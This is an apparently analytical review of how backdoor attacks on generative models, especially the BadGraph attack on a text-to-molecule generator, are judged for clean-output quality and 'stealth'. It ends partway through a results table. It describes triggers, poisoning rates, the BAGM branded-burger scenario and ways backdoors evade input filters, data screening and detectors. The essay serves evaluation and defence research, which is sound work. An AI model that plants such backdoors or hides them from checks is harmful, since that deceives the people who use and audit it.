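# Measuring whether backdoors degrade clean generation quality in generative models

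## Backdoors, clean quality and the meanings of stealth

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone hides in a machine-learning model during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The model should work as usual on all other inputs. Researchers check this in generative models, which produce pictures, text or molecules, by scoring the model's untriggered outputs and comparing the scores with those of a model that has no backdoor. Papers that introduce a new attack commonly include such a comparison, and several treat a close match as evidence that the attack is stealthy. The strength of this evidence depends on which scores are used, which model is chosen for comparison, and what "stealthy" means, since the word has at least four meanings in the literature.

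### A burger with a logo

*The Devil is in the GAN* (Rawat, Levacher and Sinn, 2021) describes a deep generative model as a neural network G that turns a random vector Z into a sample. Training adjusts G until its outputs, G(Z), follow the same distribution as the real data, such as photographs of faces. A text-to-image model also takes a written prompt. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoors in image generators, writes the model's output as M(y, ε), where y is the prompt and ε is random noise that the model gradually turns into a picture.

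*BAGM* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) illustrates a backdoor in such a model with a scenario in which a fast-food company pays a technology firm to work its brand into the firm's new image generator. When a user's prompt contains the word "burger", the company's branding will probably appear in the picture, discreetly enough to pass for ordinary detail. Unrelated prompts, such as one for a horse in a field, still produce the requested image.

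In this example, the word "burger" is the trigger, and the prompt about the horse is a clean input. The clean model is the same generator without the tampering. Clean quality, which many papers call utility, is the quality of a model's outputs on clean inputs, such as the horses it generates here.

Most reports of an attack give two percentages, the poisoning rate and the attack success rate (ASR). The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered, so 50 altered burger pictures in a training set of 1,000 make a rate of 5%. Some attackers edit the weights of a finished model instead, and those attacks have no poisoning rate. The ASR is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's intended output. If 80 of 100 burger prompts produce the logo, the ASR is 80%. This figure needs to be compared with the rate for a clean model, which will sometimes put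 a famous logo on a burger too. Vice and colleagues therefore report part of their result as a ratio, finding that their backdoors increased the bias towards the branded outputs by more than five times the usual.

An attacker has a practical reason to preserve clean quality. The US standards agency NIST (2025) separates backdoors from availability poisoning, which degrades a model on all inputs. Anyone who monitors a model's standard performance figures will usually notice availability poisoning, whereas a backdoor affects only a small set of inputs. Many organisations also download models that they could not afford to train. StyleGAN, a generator of high-resolution faces, took up to 40 days of graphics-processor time, according to Rawat and colleagues. Such an organisation does not know the trigger, but it can test the model's quality on ordinary inputs, and would do so even if it suspected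 nothing.

### Why generated outputs are harder to score

The comparison is simple for a classifier because each picture gets one label, which is either right or wrong. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) measured ten backdoor attacks on image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, the clean network labelled 94.7% of test pictures correctly. The same network with a BadNets backdoor, which uses a small visible patch as its trigger, scored 94.5% at a poisoning rate of 5%, with an ASR of 100%. The difference of 0.2 percentage points is clearly a change in the share of pictures labelled correctly, though people may disagree about whether it matters.

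A generative model's output can't be checked against a single correct answer. The prompt "A horse in a field" could properly produce a brown mare at dusk or a grey herd in the distance. Lin and colleagues contrast the limited set of labels in classification with the variety of outputs a backdoored generator can be made to produce, and they conclude that the metrics have to be more complex too. Vice and colleagues describe the output space as near-infinite and warn that human judges can be subjective or biased. Researchers therefore use indirect measures of quality, such as resemblance to real photographs or agreement with the prompt. An image can do well on one measure and badly on the other, as a superb photograph of a cow would for the horse prompt.

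Random sampling also makes clean quality harder to compare. A model given the same prompt but fresh noise produces a different image, so two batches from one clean model will get slightly different scores. A gap of that size between a clean and a backdoored model may be due to chance. Researchers handle this randomness either with distributional metrics, which compare a whole set of outputs with a reference set, or with paired metrics, which compare the two models' outputs for the same input and random seed (the number that fixes the noise).

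The choice between them depends partly on what "behaves normally" means. Rawat and colleagues formally require the backdoored generator's ordinary outputs to follow the distribution of the real data. A generator could meet this requirement even if it produced a different face from before for every random vector. Lin and colleagues define utility as the sum of squared differences between the clean and backdoored models' outputs for the same prompt and noise, which is zero only when every picture is identical. A backdoored model can therefore follow the real distribution and still have a nonzero difference, while an exact copy of a poor clean model would have zero difference without following the real distribution.

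### Four things called stealth

Whether a backdoor is stealthy depends on who might notice it and how. In work on generative models, "stealthy" most often means that clean quality is unchanged. The person who might notice is a user or buyer who runs the model on ordinary inputs and looks at the outputs or a benchmark score. In the burger example, the horses are as good as they were before the backdoor was added.

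Stealth can also mean that a person or a filter would not notice the trigger in the input. Vice and colleagues tested both odd codes and everyday words as triggers, for example replacing "cat" in a prompt with "C47". They consider the code obvious to a human observer, whereas a word like "burger" would not stand out.

*Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) found that even this sense of stealth has two sides. The paper studied text classifiers and argued that the usual metrics, clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR), do not measure stealth at all. A company that runs a classifier can screen incoming text for words that do not belong. A rare string such as "cf" in a film review is easy to catch because deleting it sharply lowers the text's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the wording is under a language model.

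An attacker can instead use a whole natural sentence, which passes that filter, but ordinary reviewers then set off the backdoor by accident. Yang and colleagues used a trigger sentence about watching the film with friends at a nearby cinema last weekend. The full sentence sent 95.97% of the test reviews to the attacker's label, and the opening words alone, up to "with my friends", sent 94.41%. In a clean model, the same fragment sent 6.90% to that label. Clean accuracy was almost unchanged, at 93.41% against 93.46% for the clean model. A review that contains only the fragment counts as a clean input, since the full trigger is absent. But as Yang and colleagues point out, a test set may hold very few examples of any given phrase, even one that is common in daily life.

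Stealth can also mean that the training data looks inconspicuous to whoever assembles or screens it, who might otherwise notice that many of the burgers come from one chain. NIST describes screening methods that look for outliers or suspicious clusters among the training examples. These methods work better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of the data, so a low poisoning rate often counts as a form of stealth.

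The altered training examples can be less conspicuous than the trigger the attacker later uses. For the Narcissus attack, Tajalli and colleagues measured the distance between altered and original CIFAR-10 pictures at 3.43 in the training data and 9.98 when the attack was used. An organisation that downloads a finished model never sees the training data, so this kind of stealth does not concern it directly.

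Finally, an attack may count as stealthy because detectors fail to flag the model. A detector looks for signs of a backdoor, for instance by trying to reconstruct the trigger or by inspecting the network's internal activity. Such a result holds only for the detectors that researchers ran. Tajalli and colleagues use "latent stealthiness" for the ideal difficulty of telling a backdoored system from a benign one, and they hold that no finite collection of tests can measure it. Researchers can measure footprints, which are differences that the backdoor leaves in the input, in the network's internal representation of the input (its features), or in the network's parameters. A backdoor that one defence misses may still leave a footprint that another can find.

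An attack with a small footprint in the input does not necessarily have a small one in the features or parameters. Tajalli and colleagues tested 76 combinations of attack, dataset and poisoning rate, ranked the attacks by each kind of footprint, and correlated the rankings on a scale where +1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Within a dataset, the average correlation was −0.09 between input and feature footprints and −0.28 between input and parameter footprints. A different attack had the smallest footprint in each of the three places. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) likewise reports that triggers invisible in the picture can be more noticeable in the features than visible ones. Both works concern classifiers, so their figures do not carry over to generators, but the distinction between the kinds of footprint does.

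In 15 of the 76 combinations in the same measurements, the ASR was below 60%, and a small footprint there may only mean that the attacker failed to implant the backdoor. A model in which the backdoor was never successfully implanted will also match the clean model very well, so a clean-quality score, like any other measure of stealth, means little without the ASR.

### The same score under different headings

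Papers seldom say which sense of stealth they mean, so the same measurements appear under different names. Rawat and colleagues define "attack stealth" as normal output on untriggered inputs, and under it they report two image-quality scores, Inception Score and Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. They report their attempts to detect the backdoor in separate columns headed "Defenses".

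*Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also uses FID, but reports it as "utility preservation", alongside scores for agreement with the prompt and visible change in the image. It uses "stealthiness" only for how often input-level detectors catch the attack. An unchanged FID would therefore make an attack stealthy under the earlier paper's definition but have no bearing on stealth under this one.

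Ye, Chen and Dai (2025) present *BadGraph*, an attack on a model that generates molecules from text. They use "stealth" to refer to quality scores close to those of a clean model, a low poisoning rate, and triggered outputs that remain chemically valid.

| Work | Models | What counts as stealth | Where scores for clean outputs go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawat and colleagues | Image and audio generators | Normal outputs on untriggered inputs | Under "attack stealth" |
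| Yang and colleagues | Text classifiers | A trigger that filters miss and users do not set off by accident | Clean accuracy, apart from stealth |
| Ye and colleagues | Text-to-molecule generator | Close quality scores, few poisoned examples, valid triggered outputs | Under "stealthiness" |
| Chen and colleagues | Text-to-image generators | Low detection rates for input-level defences | Under "utility preservation" |
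| Tajalli and colleagues | Image classifiers | Small footprints in inputs, features and parameters | Benign accuracy, apart from stealth |

### From close scores to a hidden backdoor

Defining stealth as unchanged clean quality is harmless, but it becomes a substantive claim once a reader takes it to mean that nobody will notice the backdoor. Ye and colleagues come close to this claim when they write that an attack is more stealthy the closer the backdoored model's scores are to the clean model's, and that users will find the attack hard to detect in standard testing. Inferring from close scores that a backdoor will stay hidden requires five premises.

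1. The metrics capture quality. If the backdoor made the pictures of horses worse in a way that a user would care about, the scores would move.

2. The baseline is the right one. The clean model differs from the backdoored model in the backdoor and in nothing else that affects the scores, so the gap between them reflects what the backdoor did.

3. The measured difference is small. This requires a standard for "small", ideally an equivalence margin: the largest difference that the researchers agreed, before testing, was too small to matter.

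4. A small average difference means similar behaviour on all clean inputs. What holds across thousands of mixed prompts also holds for prompts about sandwiches, restaurants or anything else that lies close to the trigger.

5. Similar clean behaviour means that the backdoor will not be found. This premise carries the argument from the one sense of stealth that quality scores address to the other three, and so to people who have more to go on than the model's ordinary outputs: those who filter its inputs, screen its training data or run detectors on the model itself.

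## Similarity, novelty, diversity and validity in molecule generation

Molecules allow a fairly direct test of whether quality metrics capture quality, because a program can check the rules of chemistry and most of the scores are short formulas that can be worked out by hand. Ye and colleagues attacked the text-to-molecule model 3M-Diffusion and judged its clean quality by the four scores its developers had used: similarity, novelty, diversity and validity. They treat a higher value of each as better. That is reasonable for similarity, but novelty and diversity can both rise when a model gets worse, and this model's validity stays at 100% even after severe damage.

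### Fingerprints and the function f

Zhu, Xiao and Honavar (2024), in *3M-Diffusion*, treat a molecule as a graph with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. Each description in their test data is paired with one real molecule that fits it, called the reference. For example, a molecule might be described as a certain kind of acid that derives from a phenylacetate and is a human metabolite. Several structures could fit that description, and Zhu and colleagues wanted the model to find more than one. They therefore needed to measure how alike two molecules are, rather than test for an exact match with the reference.

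They used molecular fingerprints. A fingerprint is a list of ones and zeros in which each entry records whether the molecule has a particular feature. The MACCS fingerprint, which Zhu and colleagues chose, has 166 entries for features that chemists fixed in advance, such as a sulphur atom or a three-membered ring. The function f is the cosine similarity of two such lists. If one molecule has a of the features, the other has b, and they share c, then

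f = c / √(ab).

Two molecules with 40 features each and 30 in common have an f of 30/40, or 0.75. The value runs from 0, for no shared features, to 1, for identical feature lists. Different molecules can have identical lists, since adding a carbon to a long chain can leave every entry unchanged.

Many other papers use the Tanimoto similarity, c / (a + b − c), which is 30/50 = 0.60 for the same pair. They usually apply it to Morgan fingerprints, which encode the surroundings of each atom instead of a fixed list of features. A threshold of 0.8 therefore means different things in different papers.

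### The four scores

Zhu and colleagues call a generated molecule "qualified" if it is chemically valid and its similarity f to the reference is above 0.5. The similarity, novelty, diversity and validity scores are based on this definition.

- Similarity is the number of qualified molecules divided by the number generated.
- Novelty is the share of the qualified molecules whose f with the reference is below 0.8.
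- Diversity is the average of 1 − f over pairs of qualified molecules.
- Validity is the number of chemically valid molecules divided by the number generated.

The denominator of similarity is unclear. Zhu and colleagues give it as 20,000 molecules, but they also describe drawing five samples per description, which would make 9,825 for the 1,965 test descriptions in ChEBI-20, one of their datasets. Ye and colleagues divide by the number of generated molecules. The definition of diversity does not specify whether both molecules in a pair must come from the same description. Mixing descriptions would raise the diversity figure, because different descriptions specify different molecules.

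The two thresholds divide the outputs into misses (f of 0.5 or less), near copies of the reference (0.8 or more) and the molecules in between, which Zhu and colleagues wanted. Similarity and novelty can therefore conflict. A model that always returned the reference would score 100% for similarity and 0% for novelty. On ChEBI-20, the language model MolT5-large came fairly close to this, with 96.88% similarity and 12.92% novelty, while 3M-Diffusion scored 87.09% and 55.36%. Multiplying the two scores gives the share of all outputs that fit the description without being near copies, which is about 12.5% for MolT5-large and 48.2% for 3M-Diffusion.

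### Ten molecules from each model

Suppose that a clean model and a backdoored model each generate ten valid molecules from clean prompts.

| | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Valid molecules | 10 of 10 (100%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |
| Qualified, f above 0.5 | 8 of 10 (80%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Novel, f also below 0.8 | 5 of 8 (62.5%) | 4 of 6 (66.7%) |
| Novel molecules as a share of all ten | 50% | 40% |

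Novelty is about four percentage points higher for the backdoored model, even though it made four useful novel molecules and the clean model made five. One novel molecule and one near copy are now too different from their references to qualify, which reduces the denominator by two but the numerator by only one. A reader who saw only the novelty column would conclude that the model had improved.

The same thing happened on a larger scale when Zhu and colleagues removed parts of their method to see what each contributed. Without two-stage training or the step that aligns text with molecules, similarity on the PubChem dataset fell from 87.05% to 10.24%, a level they considered useless in practice. Novelty rose from 64.41% to 77.89%, but the share of outputs that were both qualified and novel fell from about 56% to 8%.

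Novelty can also rise while similarity stays the same. Suppose a reference and a generated molecule each have 40 features and share 33 of them, so f is 0.825 and the generated molecule counts as a near copy. If a leaky backdoor attaches an unwanted fragment to the generated molecule, even though the prompt has no trigger, and the fragment adds eight features that the reference lacks, f falls to 33 / √(40 × 48), or about 0.75. The molecule still qualifies, but it now counts as novel. If this happened to one of the clean model's three near copies, novelty would rise from 62.5% to 75% while similarity stayed at 80%.

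Diversity has a similar weakness, because the average distance between outputs grows if the fragment appears in some of them and not in others. When Ye and colleagues altered training molecules without adding a trigger to the prompts, novelty and diversity both rose and similarity fell.

### Novelty as absence from the training set

Other work on molecule generation usually defines novelty by absence from the training data, not by comparison with a reference answer. *Language models can learn complex molecular distributions* (Flam-Shepherd, Zhu and Aspuru-Guzik, 2022) divides the number of distinct molecules absent from the training data by the number of all distinct valid molecules. Under Zhu and colleagues' definition, a molecule memorised in training counts as novel if its f with the reference is 0.6, and a molecule that no dataset contains counts as a near copy if its f is 0.9. Zhu and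 colleagues switch to the usual definition when they test their model without a text prompt.

Papers generally report the usual novelty score alongside uniqueness, the share of valid molecules that are not duplicates, but their denominators vary. *Breaking the Bottlenecks* (2026) divides both scores by all generated molecules, valid or not. *What to randomize matters* (2026) divides in steps, as Flam-Shepherd and colleagues do, and counts a molecule as novel only if it is also absent from the validation data.

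| Work | Uniqueness: distinct molecules divided by | A molecule is novel if | Novelty: novel molecules divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, with text prompts | Not among the four scores | Its f with the reference is below 0.8 | Qualified molecules |
| Flam-Shepherd and colleagues | Valid molecules | The training data lack it | Distinct valid molecules |
| *What to randomize matters* | Valid molecules | The training and validation data lack it | Distinct valid molecules |
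| *Breaking the Bottlenecks* | All generated molecules | The training data lack it | All generated molecules |

The choice of denominator for novelty can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model makes 20 valid molecules in 100 attempts, all distinct and 19 of them new, while another makes 95 valid molecules in 100 attempts, of which 90 are distinct and 81 new. As a share of distinct valid molecules, novelty is 95% for the first model and 90% for the second. As a share of all attempts, it is 19% for the first and 81% for the second. *Adversarial Learned Molecular Graph Inference and Generation* (2019) objected to the narrower denominator for this reason. Even with all attempts in the denominator, a program that assembled graphs at random ranked third for uniqueness, at 60.9%, and scored higher than two trained models on novelty.

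Uniqueness also depends on how many molecules the tester generates, because repeats become more likely as the sample grows. In *Molecular Sets (MOSES)*, a widely used benchmark (Polykovskiy, Zhebrak and colleagues, 2020), a simple statistical model's uniqueness fell from 97.4% on 1,000 molecules to 92.2% on 10,000. A fair comparison between a clean and a backdoored model therefore needs samples of the same size.

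A set of generated molecules can score high on diversity even when most of them are duplicates. *Beyond Affinity* (2026) compared programs that design molecules to bind to proteins, and one of them, MIMOSA, scored 1.00 for validity, 0.88 for diversity and 0.09 for uniqueness. If 1,000 outputs consist of 90 different molecules, each repeated about 11 times, only about 1% of the pairs are identical, so the duplicates hardly change diversity, which is the average distance between molecules. A backdoor that made a model return the same few molecules for many clean prompts could therefore lower uniqueness a great deal while hardly changing diversity, at least where the tester pools outputs from different prompts.

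Novelty is also harder to compare between a clean model and a poisoned one because their training sets differ slightly. If the backdoored model exactly reproduces an altered training molecule, that molecule is novel relative to the original data but not relative to the poisoned data. The tester has to state which training set is used to measure novelty.

Measured novelty also depends on how a paper matches molecules. Many programs write molecules in SMILES, a text notation in which CCO, OCC and C(O)C all stand for ethanol. Most papers convert each string to a standard form before comparing them. *Llamol* (2024) compares the strings directly and warns that this misses alternative spellings, so a known molecule spelled differently would count as new.

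### AddCarbon

*On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* (Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues, 2019) showed that the usual scores can mean little. Its AddCarbon program, which learns nothing, picks a molecule from the training set, inserts one carbon atom at a random place in the SMILES string, and returns the result if it is valid and not in the training set. The molecules have no practical use, yet *Graph Diffusion Transformers for Multi-Conditional Molecular Generation* (2024) reports that AddCarbon scores 99.94% for novelty and 99.86% for uniqueness, and argues from this that higher values of either do not necessarily mean a better model.

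Comparing whole distributions does not reveal the trick either. The Fréchet ChemNet Distance (FCD) compares two sets of molecules using the internal activity of a neural network, as Fréchet Inception Distance does for pictures. The benchmark *GuacaMol* (2018) converts it to a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better. *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of the work by Renz and colleagues, lists 0.871 for AddCarbon, just above a trained variational autoencoder at 0.863 and below the best trained model at 0.913. In contrast, a tree-search program with near-perfect validity, uniqueness and novelty had an FCD score of only 0.015. FCD is good at detecting molecules that differ from the training data as a group, but AddCarbon's molecules closely resemble the training data because each is a training molecule with one atom added.

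Under Zhu and colleagues' definition, AddCarbon could not produce novel molecules by editing the reference, because adding one carbon would normally leave f close to 1. It could still produce them by editing another training molecule at a moderate distance from the reference.

Ye and colleagues make their poisoned training examples in a similar way, by attaching a small fragment to known molecules while keeping the molecules valid. A backdoored model that reproduced these examples on clean prompts would score well on novelty against the original dataset, for the same reason that AddCarbon does.

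### When the decoder guarantees validity

Most papers check validity with RDKit, an open-source chemistry toolkit. *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025) describes the check as verifying that each atom has a permissible number of bonds and that the bonds in aromatic rings are consistent. A molecule containing a carbon atom with five bonds fails, for instance. A molecule that passes may still be unstable, poisonous or unrelated to the prompt. For example, Ye and colleagues chose ethylene sulphide, a small ring containing sulphur, as the fragment that their trigger should produce. The fragment is valid, although they say it may make a molecule less stable and more toxic.

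Some models cannot fail the validity check, or almost never do. Polykovskiy and colleagues attribute two scores of 100% in their benchmark to constraints built into the generators. *Sc2Mol* gives similar explanations for three more models. One assembles molecules from predefined pieces, and the other two include a component that checks validity. In the same comparison, a model that had to learn the SMILES notation itself scored 3.33%.

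3M-Diffusion rarely generates invalid molecules because its last stage, a decoder named HierVAE, builds each molecule from structural motifs such as rings. Zhu and colleagues measured 100% validity on every dataset they tried, even for a stripped-down version whose similarity had collapsed to 10.24%. Since validity did not fall when the model was damaged this badly, it cannot be expected to fall because of a backdoor. Ye and colleagues report 100% validity for every clean and backdoored model, but this reflects the decoder and is not evidence that the backdoor preserved quality.

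If a model corrects its output, a tester could measure validity before the correction, because a backdoor could make the raw outputs considerably worse without changing the corrected figure much. *Graph Diffusion Transformers for Multi-Conditional Molecular Generation* reports that DiGress, a model that edits atoms and bonds directly, scored 99.34% validity in one polymer task with rule checking and 37.56% without it.

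### Physical checks, nearest neighbours and property distributions

Recent work treats the standard scores as a starting point. *From In Silico to In Vitro* (2025) describes validity, uniqueness and novelty as a "minimal baseline" for generative models, and *Controllable Molecular Generative Foundation Models* (2026) uses uniqueness and novelty mainly as sanity checks for duplicated and memorised molecules. *ReproBAIT* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build biological AI tools, cautions that neither uniqueness nor novelty demonstrates useful biological activity. None of these papers studies backdoors, but several of the measures researchers have added could show damage that the four standard scores miss.

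Physical checks apply to models that place atoms in three-dimensional space. Franke, Schmid and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Molecular Morphing for Flexible-Size Design via Unbalanced Optimal Transport*, report 95.46% validity, 100% uniqueness and 99.75% novelty for their model, Morph, on a standard set of drug-like molecules. Only 88.30% of all attempts passed the 12 tests of PoseBusters, a program that checks for faults such as impossible bond lengths and overlapping atoms, so about 7% of attempts obeyed the rules of bonding but had an implausible shape. *Zatom-2* (2026) adds the predicted forces on the atoms, which are large when a structure is far from a resting position. If a backdoor disturbed the geometry of clean outputs, these tests could detect the change even if validity stayed the same. They would be less useful for 3M-Diffusion, whose molecules have no coordinates. A tester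 would first have to generate a shape with other software, which could add or repair faults.

Even plain validity is more informative when defined strictly. Franke and colleagues require the whole output to be one connected molecule, whereas *Zatom-2* checks only the largest piece. A model that left a stray fragment beside an otherwise good molecule would therefore lose validity only under the stricter definition.

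Nearest-neighbour measures address AddCarbon's trick. *Zatom-2* finds the most similar training molecule for each output, averages those similarities and subtracts the average from one, so near copies lower the score. *What to randomize matters* uses a stricter form of novelty that excludes minor edits of training molecules, and also counts how many training molecules the model regenerates exactly. For a poisoned model, the identity of the nearest neighbours would be as informative as their distance. If clean prompts repeatedly produced molecules closest to the altered training examples, the backdoor would be affecting clean generation. Checking this requires the training data, which people who download a finished model don't usually have.

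The same paper also reports a "yield", the number of novel, distinct and valid molecules per 10,000 samples. This count avoids the shrinking denominator. In the ten-molecule example, the equivalent count of qualified and novel molecules falls from five to four as quality falls. *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?* (2026) reports a success rate, the share of outputs that satisfy every constraint in the task. This rate could show whether a backdoored model still follows clean instructions when there is no single reference to compare with.

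Property distributions add information about the outputs as a group. In *Graph Diffusion Transformers for Multi-Conditional Molecular Generation*, the model GDSS scored 99.1% for validity and 0.89 for diversity in a polymer task while using only one of the 11 atom types in the data. Counting the atom types was enough to reveal this failure. Bian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Flat Walks*, found that changing how a model reads a molecule could improve the match with the training distribution while lowering validity, uniqueness and novelty, so reporting only the distribution match or only the other three scores can hide a change in the rest.

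Franke and colleagues compare seven properties with the training data, including the number of rings and of heavy atoms (those other than hydrogen). FlowMol3 had the highest validity in their comparison, 99.35%, but its molecules averaged 22.09 heavy atoms, against 24.64 in the training data. If a fragment leaked into clean outputs and added a three-atom ring to one in ten, the averages would rise by 0.3 heavy atoms and 0.1 rings. The standard deviations in the drug-like training set are about 5.3 heavy atoms and one ring, so these shifts would be easy to miss in a small sample. If the fragment contained an element that is rare in clean outputs, such as sulphur, counting that element would show the leak much more clearly than either average.

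## Two experiments on backdoored molecule generators

BadGraph makes 3M-Diffusion attach ethylene sulphide, a small sulphur ring, to the requested molecule whenever the prompt contains a trigger. In most tests the trigger was "[THIIRANE]", another name for the ring, placed at the start of the prompt. Ye and colleagues state that the backdoored model's output should equal the clean model's on clean prompts. Their measurements are less strict, because all four quality scores are averages over a whole test set.

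### Four datasets and six poisoning rates

3M-Diffusion's training has three stages. The model learns to match descriptions with molecules, a decoder learns to build molecules from numerical codes, and a diffusion model learns to turn a description into a code. In their main experiment, Ye and colleagues poisoned the data for only the last two stages. They used four datasets (PubChem, ChEBI-20, PCDes and MoMu) and poisoning rates of 9%, 14%, 19%, 24%, 29% and 34%. They also trained their own clean model on each dataset with the settings Zhu and colleagues had published, and they report averages of three runs.

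At the highest poisoning rate, the attacker has altered 34% of the training data. Ye and colleagues argue that people who download only the finished model may still not notice the attack. The attack success rate (ASR) rose from 41% at the lowest poisoning rate to 85% at the highest on PCDes, and from 50% to 86% on MoMu. The clean scores at the 34% rate are therefore the most important to check, because the backdoor usually works at that rate.

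| Dataset | Model | ASR | Similarity | Novelty | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubChem | Clean, as published | – | 87.1 | 64.4 | 33.4 |
| | Clean, retrained | – | 86.3 | 61.2 | 32.7 |
| | Backdoored, 34% | 82.0 | 87.5 | 64.9 | 34.9 |
| PCDes | Clean, as published | – | 81.6 | 63.7 | 32.4 |
| | Clean, retrained | – | 80.8 | 69.0 | 34.2 |
| | Backdoored, 34% | 85.0 | 82.0 | 72.3 | 33.3 |
| MoMu | Clean, as published | – | 24.6 | 98.2 | 37.7 |
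| | Clean, retrained | – | 26.4 | 98.1 | 37.9 |
| | Backdoored, 34% | 86.0 | 36.1 | 98.1 | 37.8 |

All figures are percentages, and validity was 100% in every row. Ye and colleagues add that the outputs stay valid even when a triggered prompt fails to produce the ring, and they take this as further evidence that the model keeps its basic abilities. However, the decoder would ensure valid outputs even if the model had lost those abilities.

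They conclude that most differences are below five points and that the loss of quality on clean prompts is negligible. On PCDes, no score changed by more than 3.5 points at any poisoning rate. Results on the other datasets are less consistent.

### Two clean models that disagree

The retrained clean models do not always reproduce the published scores. Two teams training the same clean model on the same data got novelty scores that were further apart than those of a clean and a backdoored model trained by one team. On ChEBI-20, the retrained model's novelty differed by 8.2 points from the 55.4% that Zhu and colleagues reported, while no backdoored model differed from the retrained one by more than 6.7 points. On PCDes, the retrained model differed from the published score by 5.3 points and from the backdoored models by at most 3.3.

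The backdoor's effect also appears larger or smaller depending on which clean model is used for comparison. At the 34% rate on PubChem, novelty is 3.7 points above the retrained clean model's but only 0.5 above the published model's. On PCDes, it is 3.3 points above the retrained model's and 8.6 above the published model's.

Ye and colleagues presumably used the same methods for their clean and backdoored models, so the effects of any differences from Zhu and colleagues' methods should largely cancel when they compare the two models. The gap between the teams therefore shouldn't be treated as the margin of error for every comparison in the paper. Two of Ye and colleagues' control experiments are a better guide to how much the scores vary without a backdoor.

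In one control, they put the trigger into a third of the training descriptions but left the molecules unchanged. The resulting model never produced the ring and scored 84.2% for similarity, 60.5% for novelty and 32.6% for diversity. In the other, they altered only the data for the matching stage. The ASR was again zero, and the scores were 86.4%, 61.0% and 33.5%. The paper is inconsistent about which dataset this second control used, but its clean scores are the PubChem ones.

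Neither of these models has a working backdoor, but one differs from the clean model by 2.1 points in similarity, more than the 1.2 points for the model with an ASR of 82%. A similarity difference of this size is therefore weak evidence of any effect from the backdoor, good or bad. The two ASRs of zero also show that the model hardly ever makes this ring by chance, so the backdoor accounts for almost all of the 82%.

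### Similarity on MoMu

The largest change in the main experiment was an apparent improvement on MoMu. The clean model's similarity was 26.4%, and the backdoored models scored 30.5%, 34.3%, 34.1%, 35.0%, 35.2% and 36.1% as the poisoning rate rose. At the highest rate, the backdoored model produced over a third more qualified molecules than the clean model from the same clean prompts.

Sampling noise is too small to account for this. MoMu has 4,554 test descriptions, so even if all the molecules generated for one description qualified or failed together, the standard error of the clean score would be only about 0.65 points. An unlucky training run for the clean model is not a convincing explanation either, because the published clean score is even lower, at 24.6%.

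It is unclear why poisoning should help. The altered examples might act as regularisation, keeping the model from fitting its training data too closely. That would matter most for test prompts unlike the training data, as MoMu's seem to be. Ye and colleagues list the same number of training pairs (7,474) and validation pairs (1,051) for MoMu and PCDes, and only the test sets differ in size. If the pairs themselves are also the same, then the same training gives a clean similarity of about 81% on PCDes's test prompts and 26% on MoMu's, and the same poisoning changed similarity by 1.2 points on PCDes and 9.7 on MoMu.

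Another possible cause is a change in the mix of training molecules. 3M-Diffusion accepts molecules of up to 30 atoms, and the ring adds three, so Ye and colleagues drop a pair from the training data when its enlarged molecule exceeds the limit. A poisoned dataset therefore lacks some of the largest molecules in the clean dataset, and the number missing grows with the poisoning rate. This could affect the scores even if the trigger itself had no effect.

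Both ideas are hypotheses, and the follow-up experiments do not test either one on MoMu because they all use PubChem's clean scores as their baseline. Training a clean model without the dropped pairs would distinguish the second idea from the first.

If stealth means closeness to the clean model, a rise of 9.7 points counts against the attack just as a fall would. But a buyer who knew the published score and tested the model before using it would find it better than advertised and have little reason to complain.

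### Rises that absolute values hide

Ye and colleagues print the absolute difference from the clean score beside each backdoored score, so a rise of 3.7 points looks the same as a fall of 3.7 points. The signed differences show that novelty and diversity rise at all six poisoning rates on both ChEBI-20 and PubChem.

Six rises out of six are weaker evidence of an effect here than six independent comparisons would give, because all six use the same clean score. If that score happens to be too low, every difference comes out too high. If the backdoor had no effect, the clean score and the six backdoored scores would be seven draws from one distribution. Each would be equally likely to be the lowest, so all six comparisons would show a rise one time in seven. With six independent comparisons, that would happen only one time in 64.

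Diversity on PCDes shows a similar pattern in the opposite direction, falling 0.3 to 0.9 points below the clean score at all six poisoning rates. A slight overestimate of the clean score would be enough to produce this pattern.

For PubChem, however, two separately trained controls without a working backdoor can be compared with the clean model. Their novelty scores of 60.5% and 61.0% are close to its 61.2%. Ye and colleagues also trained 14 PubChem models with working backdoors at poisoning rates of 31% or more, varying the trigger, its position, the attached fragment or the stages they poisoned. Novelty in these models ranged from 61.8% to 71.0%, higher than in the clean model and both controls. An error in the clean model's score is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, and training on altered molecules probably does raise this model's novelty on clean prompts.

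The evidence for diversity is slightly weaker, since one control without a backdoor scored 33.5% and a model trained to attach a different fragment, thiophene, scored 33.2%. All the models with the original ring scored at least 34.0%. ChEBI-20 has no comparable controls, so a shared error is still possible there.

### The ring without the trigger

A third control may help explain these rises. Ye and colleagues attached the ring to a third of the training molecules but put no trigger in the descriptions, so the model could not learn when to add it. The model produced the ring 36.4% of the time, roughly its frequency in the training data. Similarity fell by 8.0 points, novelty rose by 13.1 and diversity rose by 23.3.

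Ye and colleagues call this a severe degradation of clean quality. That description is reasonable, but it conflicts with their statement that larger values of all four scores mean better molecules. By that rule, the model got worse on one score, stayed level on validity and improved on two, and one of those improvements is by far the largest change in the paper. Their description makes sense only if moving away from the clean model's scores is bad in either direction.

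Every output is valid, so similarity and novelty together show what share of the outputs are misses, near copies of the reference, or molecules in between. The table gives these shares for PubChem. They are approximate because they are calculated from the average scores.

| PubChem model | ASR | Misses | In between | Near copies | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 13.7 | 52.8 | 33.5 | 32.7 |
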